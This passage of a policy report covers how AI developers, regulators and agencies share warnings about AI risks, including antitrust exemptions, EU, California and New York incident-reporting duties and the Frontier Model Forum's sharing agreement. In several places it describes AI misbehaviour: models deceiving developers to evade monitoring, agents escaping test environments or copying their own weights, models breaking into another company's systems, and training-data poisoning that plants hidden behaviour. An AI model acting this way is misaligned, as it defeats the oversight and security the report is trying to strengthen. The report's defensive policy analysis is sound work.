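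The listed risks include theft of models by certain foreign countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure and AI that escapes human oversight. The developer in the waterworks example could therefore warn other developers about its user. The law would not cover a warning about someone planning a stabbing, and neither does the 2015 Act.

Several conditions narrow the exemption. Security must be the "exclusive purpose" of the cooperation, with no more than an insubstantial part serving any other aim. Companies that receive information must have internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. If someone sues, the company has to prove that it met the test and acted in good faith, so it might win under the exemption but would still face the legal costs of defending the case.

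The rules on delay are looser in one respect, because the bill's express ban on using the exemption for price-fixing, boycotts or dividing markets mentions only the clause on information. A group that agreed to hold back its models would still have to satisfy the exclusive-purpose test. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed this test or was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they began, but they would not have to wait for approval, and the department could not make the notice public.

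The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. Their announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes sharing threat information and coordinating defences but does not mention agreed delays. Google, several trade associations and AI safety groups supported the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of these groups, argued that it would remove companies' excuse for staying silent. The argument is fair even if the legal danger is small, though an exemption would not require anyone to speak.

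A companion bill in the House had nine cosponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, where the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley rejected antitrust exemptions for AI companies at a hearing on 15 September. Hawley asked whether the companies wanted to "collude together", according to Mark's *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (2026).

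The sponsors could also pursue the proposal through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Claims Journal cites an unnamed person who said in September that the proposal had become part of that bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, though it might not survive the negotiations.

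The defence bill then stalled. In July the Senate had failed to begin debate on its version, by a vote of 50 to 46 when 60 were needed, according to MeriTalk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 December lawmakers were still trying to add chip export controls to the final text. No exemption for AI warnings was therefore in force at the start of December. If the proposal does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Schiff's party will control both houses of the new Congress.

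### Four remedies

| Remedy | Who could still take action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | Anyone who claims that the companies went beyond it; foreign authorities | Hard to correct if Congress draws it too widely or too narrowly |
| Agency guidance | Private plaintiffs, states and foreign authorities | The next administration can withdraw it |
| Advance review of a specific plan | The same, and the agency itself if it changes its mind | Slow, and limited to the plan described |
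| A neutral body that handles all sharing | Anyone, but with less to complain about | The body may pass on too much, or become a meeting place for rivals |

A statute gives the strongest protection, but Congress has to predict which risks will matter. Felstead suggests starting from an existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. It requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason, and participants that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Joint safety tests would probably qualify, but an agreed pause would not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead therefore proposes a narrow exception for temporary pauses that outsiders can review.

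Guidance is quicker to write and correct. It doesn't bind courts, though according to Mondaq, judges may find it persuasive in private and state lawsuits. The agencies could meet much of the need for technical warnings by extending the 2014 statement to cover flaws in AI models, escapes from test environments and stolen weights.

In an advance review, companies describe their plan and the Justice Department replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue or that it declines to say. The last answer could leave developers worse off than before they asked, and Felstead suggests this may be why they had not requested a review. One of the Chamber's experts asked for prompt replies. The agencies showed that these are possible in 2020, when they promised to answer requests about joint work on the COVID-19 pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Seven days is still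 too slow for an urgent warning, so companies would need approval for the whole scheme in advance.

A neutral body can remove launch dates and prices from a warning before passing it on. Gold Eagle, the clearing house for software flaws, works partly this way, with government departments coordinating the companies' findings (National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*). The Frontier Model Forum also runs a sharing arrangement for its members. But sending messages through a third party does not make them lawful. If a neutral body told each developer that the others would delay their models provided everyone did, a court could treat that body as the centre of a single agreement among them.

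These remedies work well together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. A neutral body with published guidance would probably be enough for technical warnings. Developers that want to agree to a pause would need a statute, because guidance would leave them exposed to lawsuits over what may be a per se violation. Congress could pass the part of the Banks and Schiff bill on information sharing without the part on delays, which is what much of the opposition objects to.

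### Smaller developers' fear of exclusion

Some smaller technology companies fear that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS. The leaders could keep warnings among themselves, which would make outsiders' products less safe. They could agree on safety tests that only a company with thousands of specialised chips could run. They could also use an agreed slowdown to protect their current sales from a newcomer, if they persuaded regulators to impose the same limits on everyone. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

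Established companies have misused safety rules before. In 1980 American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued and won in 1988, eight years after the vote, when the Supreme Court refused to give the steel company in the case immunity from antitrust law.

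Supporters of the Banks and Schiff bill reply that it would apply to organisations of any size and would not permit boycotts disguised as information sharing. Denise Anderson, who heads the health industry's information-sharing centre, said the bill would also help hospitals and others that depend on AI. Both points are true of the information clause, but the bill does not require a group of large developers to admit a small one or send it a warning.

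The large developers have good reasons to start with a small group. Every new member is another possible leak, and some may have links to the attackers. Singapore's banks began with six members to build trust. But those reasons justify security checks but not a minimum size. Lawmakers could make any exemption conditional on published entry rules that applicants of any size can meet, low fees for small companies and an appeal to someone outside the group. Some developers would still fail the security checks, but the clearing house could send them the technical fix without the details of the attack.

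## Duties on AI developers

An antitrust exemption would allow rival AI developers to warn each other but would not require them to. Lawmakers have begun to require developers to report dangerous events, nearly always to a public authority. The main exceptions are duties between companies in the same supply chain, such as a developer and a customer that builds a product on its model. No AI law in the EU, California or New York requires a developer to warn its rivals.

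### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a *provider* is a company that puts an AI system or model on the market. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and for the most advanced general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of the most advanced models.

| Rule | What the company must share | Direction | Deadline | Maximum fine | In force |
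|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most advanced models | Developer to authority | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Provider to authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruption | Set by each member state | 2 August 2026, but see below |
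| AI Act, Article 26 | Serious incidents noticed by a deployer | Deployer to provider, then to authority | Immediately | As for Article 55 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Known failures and technical information | Supplier to the maker of a high-risk system | None fixed | As for Article 55 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Developer to authority | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
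| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incidents | Developer to authority | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for supervising such models. The article does not specify how many days developers have to report, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A voluntary code of practice sets those deadlines, and the Commission accepts following the code as a way to comply.

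The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that reads about a power cut in the news therefore has no deadline until it connects the power cut with its model.

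The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and what the developer has done. The developer must update the report every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then send a full analysis of the cause within 60 days. That analysis must include any pattern of near misses that is probably connected to the incident. Under the code, developers therefore have to report near-miss data only after a serious incident.

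The European Commission's *Article 73*, which covers high-risk systems, sets similar deadlines for reporting serious incidents. It also bars a provider that has not yet told the authorities about an incident from altering the system in ways that could hide the cause. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by August 2025 but published only a draft that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

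The EU then postponed much of the high-risk regime. It passed the amendments quickly so that they would take effect before the original start date of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 73 kept that date. But Article 73 has practically nothing to apply to until the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and exam marking, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices.

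This delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

California's law sets a higher threshold than the EU code for some events. A *critical safety incident* under SB 53 is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
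- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The EU code would give a developer five days to report the theft of its model weights. In California, the developer would have to report the theft only if somebody was hurt as a result.

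Reports in California go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that the office will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* also requires the office to send legislators an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. Outsiders will therefore have little official information about how the duty is working during its first year.

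New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the Act adopts some of California's key definitions but differs from that state's law in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident after identifying it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law firm Davis Polk adds that this office may accept federal reporting rules as an alternative. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

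The fines vary widely. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Heavy fines can encourage companies to report everything, as the banking model showed, but a developer of that size might regard $1 million as a small price for keeping an embarrassing event quiet.

When several authorities receive reports, the evidence can become scattered again. For example, one developer might report a theft of weights to the AI Office while another reports a deceptive model to California. If the same attackers were behind both events, neither authority could discover this unless one told the other.

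### Information that must move between companies

Under the AI Act, companies owe some duties to each other. Suppose a software company uses a developer's model to build a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. An ambulance service uses the system, which ranks a call about a heart attack as minor, and the patient dies.

Once the postponed rules apply, the ambulance service must immediately tell the software company, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The software company must report to the national authority as soon as it suspects that its system caused the death, and within ten days. Under the code, the developer must report to the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

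The duty to share information is weakest between the software company and the developer. Article 25 mainly covers information going from the developer to the software company. The two must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the software company needs to comply with the Act. The article does not expressly require the software company to tell the developer about the death, although the two could add that duty to their contract. Under the code, developers should give customers and users a way to report incidents and should also look for them in press and police reports, but the code cannot make a customer use that channel.

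Another company may have built a similar system on the same model. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give such companies up-to-date documentation of a model's capabilities and limitations. Updating a document is a slow way to warn them about a fatal error. If a developer neglects its documentation duty, companies that build on its model can complain to the European Commission.

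The July 2026 amendments strengthened Article 25. Parliamentary negotiators wanted cooperation duties to apply to developers of general-purpose models and to carry penalties, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. The new text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, adds AI models to the list of things a written agreement must cover.

It also covers companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to screen job applicants. The original provider must tell them about "known limitations and failure modes" and give them technical access for testing. But the provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore easily keep its failures to itself, though it will lose some customers or leave them to break its terms.

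Written agreements also suit simple supply chains better than complicated ones. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a think tank on European regulation, points out that AI supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. A company may combine one developer's model with another's search tool and a third company's safety filter. Each supplier would have a contract with that company but not with the other suppliers, even if a fault arises only when their products work together.

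### The agreement between rival developers

Information sharing between rival AI developers depends on voluntary promises. In July 2023, leading AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including one to share information about AI risks with each other and with governments. Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept all eight. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above half.

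The Frontier Model Forum, which several of the companies founded that same month, took until March 2025 to get its members to sign a sharing agreement. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities*: flaws in models that could compromise their safety or security, such as prompts that get past safeguards (jailbreaks)
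- *Threats*: attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who is behind them and how they work
- *Capabilities of concern*: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards or repairing their own systems. A developer that learns of a rival's new hacking capability may use the warning to prepare its defences, but not to plan a competing product. This limit is contractual, so enforcing it is up to the members.

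The agreement's categories are narrow. The suspicious user in the waterworks example threatened a water company, not an AI model, so a warning about that user would not obviously count as a threat under the agreement. If the user had relied on a jailbreak, the developer could share it as a vulnerability, but other developers might learn how the safeguards failed without learning the intended target.

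The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum says the exchange helped members make their models safer.

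The update does not give the number of warnings or describe how any of them prevented harm. Outsiders can't tell whether one member supplies most of the information, as one company did in the government's cyber feed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, judged that details of how members implemented and used the agreement were unclear. It found no public evidence that xAI, which was not a Forum member, systematically shared incident data with other companies.

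Developers outside the agreement weaken it by more than their share of the total. Suppose a malicious user loses an account at one of ten developers and moves to another, choosing both at random. If six of the ten share warnings, the chance that both developers are among them is 6/10 × 5/9, or 33%. If eight share, it is 62%. A user who knows which developers share warnings can go to one that does not. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership.

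Developers have a stronger reason to share when somebody threatens their own business. In 2026, American developers exchanged information about Chinese companies they suspected of copying their models. The copying method, *distillation*, trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's testimony to Congress, warned that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the new model openly, criminals can use it with no developer to stop them.

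A developer that detects distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers, may see only a few thousand suspicious accounts, while the copier collects answers from several developers at once. Sharing account details helps all of these developers. It also protects their revenue, so sharing in this case is weak evidence that they would share an embarrassing near miss.

Some sharing with governments is also voluntary. Meserole told Congress that many developers already have their own channels to the US government, including to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said officials should improve these channels before creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law, export controls and when information given to an agency might become public.

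Developers' own policies have promised less than a legal duty would require. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had committed to telling a US government body if a model needed protections above a certain level, and that Google DeepMind "aimed" to share information about unmitigated risks to public safety. It found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Chinese developers were legally required to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities, but this duty was designed to control information rather than to prevent disasters.

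### Whether to make near misses reportable

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that near misses should generally be shared through voluntary channels. The Forum accepted that minor incidents and early warning signs can matter for safety, but argued that a broad duty to report them would overwhelm authorities with weak signals. It also argued that companies would interpret a vague duty in different ways, making their reports hard to compare.

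The brief also warns against letting a voluntary exchange trigger a legal duty. Suppose an engineer tells other developers that an agent nearly deleted a customer's database. If the law made near misses reportable, that message would be evidence that the company knew of one, and its lawyers might want to approve every such message first. This would slow sharing, as legal reviews did before the 2015 cyber law.

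One reason to make sharing compulsory is that the Forum's agreement does not bind developers outside it. Even members may keep an event to themselves, and the information they do share does not necessarily reach an authority that could compare it with intelligence or with reports from other industries. Gomez and colleagues argued that a duty beginning only after harm can come too late.

The code of practice acknowledges that information about events leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of the incident. It therefore tells developers to keep track of relevant information in advance. This preserves evidence for an investigation, but does not let anyone compare near misses across developers before the incident.

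The disagreement is largely about whether near misses at AI developers resemble those in aviation. Pilots' mistakes often go unrecorded unless the pilot reports them, but an AI agent's actions are usually logged. An inspector could use the logs to check whether a developer had failed to report a blocked attempt to copy a model's weights, which makes a duty to share easier to enforce. Engineers' suspicions and tentative explanations are more like a pilot's account, so the Forum's argument is much stronger for them.

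A short compulsory list of logged events would therefore leave most near misses in voluntary channels. The list could include any case where an agent got out of its test environment or tried to disable its monitoring. Lawmakers could reduce the Forum's second worry by providing that a message sent through a recognised exchange is not itself evidence of a failure to report. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping any new duty narrow, because they would be among the first companies to bear it, but the banking evidence on excessive reporting partly supports their arguments.

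### What is particular to AI

Very few companies develop frontier AI. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. If fifteen developers each reported ten serious near misses a month, a clearing house would receive 150 reports a month, fewer than NASA's aviation reporting system receives in one working day. Analysts could study each AI report properly and phone the engineers involved.

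This depends on lawmakers keeping the group small. The AI Act presumes a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The same experts warned that this threshold could capture hundreds of models within a few years and asked the Commission to update it. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

Because there are so few AI developers, a clearing house for them would gain less from counting events than one for airlines or banks. But developers train their models in similar ways, and a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a single well-described report may be enough to justify a warning. Speed matters more than statistics in such cases because a jailbreak can spread online within hours of its discovery, which makes a fifteen-day reporting deadline too slow to prevent the spread.

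Some AI findings are dangerous to describe. Suppose a developer discovers that phrasing a question a certain way makes its model give accurate help with a biological weapon. Other developers would need the question and the answer to test their own models, but a report that included them could help an attacker who obtained it.

The code's final report must cover the inputs that led to the harmful output and how they got past the safeguards. If developers comply fully, the AI Office will gradually build up a file of methods for defeating the safeguards of the world's most advanced models. The Forum's collections of jailbreaks carry the same risk. Developers could reduce this risk by sending a short description first and letting a few cleared specialists see the details on a secure system. Alternatively, the developer that found a harmful input could test it on rivals' models, with their permission,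 and tell each rival only whether it worked, which would avoid creating another copy of the input.

Many important events happen at a developer before it releases a model. Article 73 does not apply to them, because it covers systems already on the market. The code covers a model's whole life, including development, and counts a model copying its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. But if an agent left its test environment and was stopped before it did any harm, that would probably not count as a serious incident.

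California addresses internal use more directly. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the text of SB 53 published by Sidley. These summaries need not list near misses, so an official could not check a developer's view that the risk of escape is low against the number of attempted escapes.

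A model that is not on the market can still harm outside organisations. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to warn another organisation when the developer's model has broken into that organisation's systems, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's in July 2026. The developer must tell an authority if the event meets the reporting threshold, but the victim then depends on the authority to pass on the warning or on the developer to give one voluntarily.

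A duty to report what the developer knows may produce very little information about open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards and run them where the developer cannot see. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the terms agreed for New York's law allow a developer's report to describe the limits of what it knows if someone unconnected to the developer has modified the model.

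The EU has kept more of the burden on the developer. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from making written agreements, but it does not exempt suppliers of general-purpose models. A developer of an open-weight model could meet this duty with standard terms that every customer accepts when downloading it. The developer could use those terms to disclose known failures and ask customers to report new ones, though criminals would ignore the request and even honest customers might never reread the terms.

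Lawmakers could put a duty on companies that host open-weight models for others, since these companies at least know who pays for the computers. This duty would not cover people who run a model on their own machines. The best evidence about them may come from victims, police reports and security companies, and a clearing house for AI incidents would miss it if it accepted reports only from developers.

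### Bills before Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require companies that train frontier models to report safety incidents, plan for severe risks and submit to review by independent organisations. The bill came from a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. They split the draft into separate bills because up to eight committees would have had to consider the full draft.

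Eleven of the bills passed the House Science Committee in the summer, but the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House might be able to vote on a combined bill in December.

For three years, unless Congress extended the period, the draft would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become a federal matter. One advantage for sharing warnings would be that a single authority could compare reports from every American developer.

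The state duties could end before the federal one starts. If a federal AI duty took as long to come into force as the one in the 2022 cyber incident law, the three years could run out before developers had filed any reports. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal system was ready to receive reports.

A narrower bill, S. 5601, would use the Defense Department's buying power. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would apply to companies that have or want defence contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total, and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that did.

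These suppliers would report thefts, espionage, sabotage and other important security incidents affecting their models when they bid for a contract, and confirm the information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security. The defence secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees of both houses.

The bill would cover insider threats and thefts that California's law covers only if somebody is hurt. A developer would owe reports only if it held or sought large defence contracts, or if it supplied a model to a company that did and agreed to pass on the information that company needed. The bill was before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October. Both bills, like the antitrust proposal, will lapse unless Congress passes them before January.

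## Duties on government bodies

AI developers increasingly have to report to government bodies, but those bodies rarely have to warn anyone else. Agencies also hold their own anomaly data, some of which nobody else has, and most relevant laws allow them to share it but don't require it.

### What agencies know that others do not

| Body | What it may hold | Who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | A foreign state's plans; software flaws that the agency found and kept secret | The companies under threat; the software's maker |
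| Cyber agency | Reports of break-ins from many industries | Each victim, which knows only about its own break-in |
| AI testing institute | Results from several developers' unreleased models | Rival developers; owners of systems that those models could attack |
| Sector regulator | Faults at the companies it supervises | Regulators of other industries that use the same AI product |

An intelligence agency's knowledge can be useful even to a very capable developer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe in *AI Integrity* how attackers can plant a hidden behaviour in a model by publishing text that its developer will collect as training data. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough, whatever the size of the model tested. A developer would struggle to find so few documents by checking samples, but an agency that was reading the attackers' messages might know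 where the documents were.

The US government is also gathering its own test results. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies assess in secret how well AI models can attack computer systems. Developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The NSA could therefore learn that a model can break into a widely used product before the product's maker does. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the agencies.

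Government bodies may soon receive reports of near misses too. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that on 16 October 2026 three agencies asked developers to tell two government centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA, about "control incidents" during training and testing. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. If an outsider tricked the agent into acting, the event does not count. Developers that comply would let the two centres compare incidents across rival companies, but the request is voluntary and does not address what the centres owe companies in return.

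An agency cannot decide alone to share some of the information it holds, such as the foreign partner's tip in the waterworks example. Intelligence services normally pass on a partner's secrets only with the partner's consent, because the partner might otherwise stop sending information.

### The 2004 Act and the leak of 2010

Congress responded to the failures before the September 2001 attacks with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The Act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies. It also required the president to build an "information sharing environment", a set of common rules, standards and connected systems through which federal agencies, states, local authorities and companies could share information about terrorism. A programme manager oversaw the work across the government. The Act required this system to be built but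 did not specify which officials had to pass which warnings to whom.

Building the system took more than a decade. GAO put the sharing of terrorism information on its list of high-risk government activities in January 2005. In 2011 it found progress, but no complete plan of what remained to be done and what it would cost. GAO removed the subject from the list in 2017. That year three inspectors general found that agencies were committed to sharing, but made 23 recommendations for improving it.

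In 2012, a Senate subcommittee was harsher than GAO about the "fusion centres", where state and local officials pool information with federal agencies. It examined 610 draft reports the centres had produced over 13 months. Federal reviewers had blocked 188 of them, many because they contained nothing useful or might have violated people's rights. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist plot. The Department of Homeland Security replied that the findings were out of date. Both reviews could be right, because GAO had mainly judged whether agencies had built what they promised, and a government can complete a sharing system but put little of value into it.

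Wide sharing also made a large leak possible. The State Department had put many diplomatic cables on a classified Defense Department network so that soldiers and analysts across the government could search them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published them. The State Department then cut its database off from the network, and the Defense Department restricted copying onto discs and memory sticks. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to monitor their classified networks and set up programmes to detect insiders who might leak.

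The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of readers. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking a database in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is about 1% with 1,000 readers and over 99% with 500,000.

A 2009 directive requires American intelligence agencies to let authorised staff in other agencies discover that a relevant record exists, even if those staff must then ask for its contents. This exposes less information than sharing the full record. An FBI analyst searching for Mihdhar's name in such a system in 2001 would have learned that the CIA had a file on him. The method works only if someone already has a name to search for, so it would not have connected the scattered clues about the 2009 airliner plot.

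### Gateways in Britain and a duty in the EU

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes the permissive approach. It amends the rules on the security of essential services and digital companies, which several regulators enforce. The UK government's *Information sharing* (2025) explains that the existing gateways are ambiguous, and that no explicit one lets these regulators share information with the government department responsible for the rules. The Bill makes four changes:

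- Regulators may exchange information with other UK public authorities, such as the tax authority or the register of companies.
- Regulators may exchange information with government departments to evaluate the rules or to develop policy on cyber security and national security.
- A recipient that wants to pass information on for a purpose outside the rules must get the consent of any business that can be identified from it.
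- Regulators may give GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, lists of the digital and IT service companies registered with them, so that it can decide whom to help first in an incident.

The changes take effect two months after the Bill receives royal assent. They would remove the excuse that sharing is forbidden, which mattered greatly in August 2001, but an official who fears blame could still withhold information. Sharing would also be limited to listed purposes. A regulator that noticed a dangerous fault in an AI product would have to check that the recipient needed the information for one of them and that the disclosure was proportionate.

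Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a national authority that learns of a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system to notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not the authority has acted on the incident. The Act links this notice to the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, which national authorities use to warn one another. If the incident breached fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. For example, if recruitment software in Spain rejected every applicant over 50, the Spanish equality body should hear about it even if the first report went to a product safety regulator.

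The duty will apply to little until the postponed rules on high-risk systems start. It is also weaker for general-purpose models, whose developers report mainly to the Commission's AI Office. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a national authority can ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model if it cannot finish an investigation without that information, so it must already suspect something before it asks. The Office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

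### Telling a software maker about a flaw

Government agencies seldom have a legal duty to warn companies. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, is a partial exception. An authority or response team that receives a company's early warning must reply without undue delay, within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the company asks for it. The reply goes to the company that reported the incident, not to other companies at risk.

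The American process for software flaws shows how an agency decides whether to warn anyone at all. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in, say, a phone's operating system can tell the maker, which will repair it, or keep it secret and use it to spy on foreign targets. Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017, the decision is not the agency's alone. It works as follows:

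1. The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat informs the other members of a board drawn from ten departments and agencies, normally within one business day.
3. Members have five business days to agree or object. If they object, they discuss the case with the agency that submitted it.
4. If the disagreement continues, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
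5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year.

The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and police work against how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. It also considers relations with companies and allies.

Critics most often cite a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it in April 2017. A month later, attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had released a fix in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations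 had not installed it. An earlier warning would have given them years, rather than two months, to do so.

The government does not have to submit a flaw to the process if it has promised a contractor or foreign partner not to reveal it. In 2016, under earlier rules, the FBI did not submit a method for unlocking an iPhone because it had bought the use of the method but not the technical details. The NSA, which has the most to gain from keeping flaws secret, serves as the secretariat. A president can change the process without asking Congress because it is a presidential policy, and a 2017 bill to put it into law failed.

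Defenders of secrecy argue that others rarely find the same flaw. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws each year. Researchers at Harvard, using different data, estimated 15% to 20%. At a constant rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is 25% on the first estimate and 56% to 67% on the second. Both estimates predate AI models that can search software for flaws, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

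AI also makes disclosure more dangerous in the short term, because attackers can study a patch to learn what flaw it fixes. They can now use AI to write an attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The board's decision is therefore useful only if somebody helps users install the patch quickly.

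The 2017 rules concern weaknesses that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A prompt that makes an AI model explain how to build a weapon is not obviously such a weakness, so an agency that discovered such a prompt might not have to submit it.

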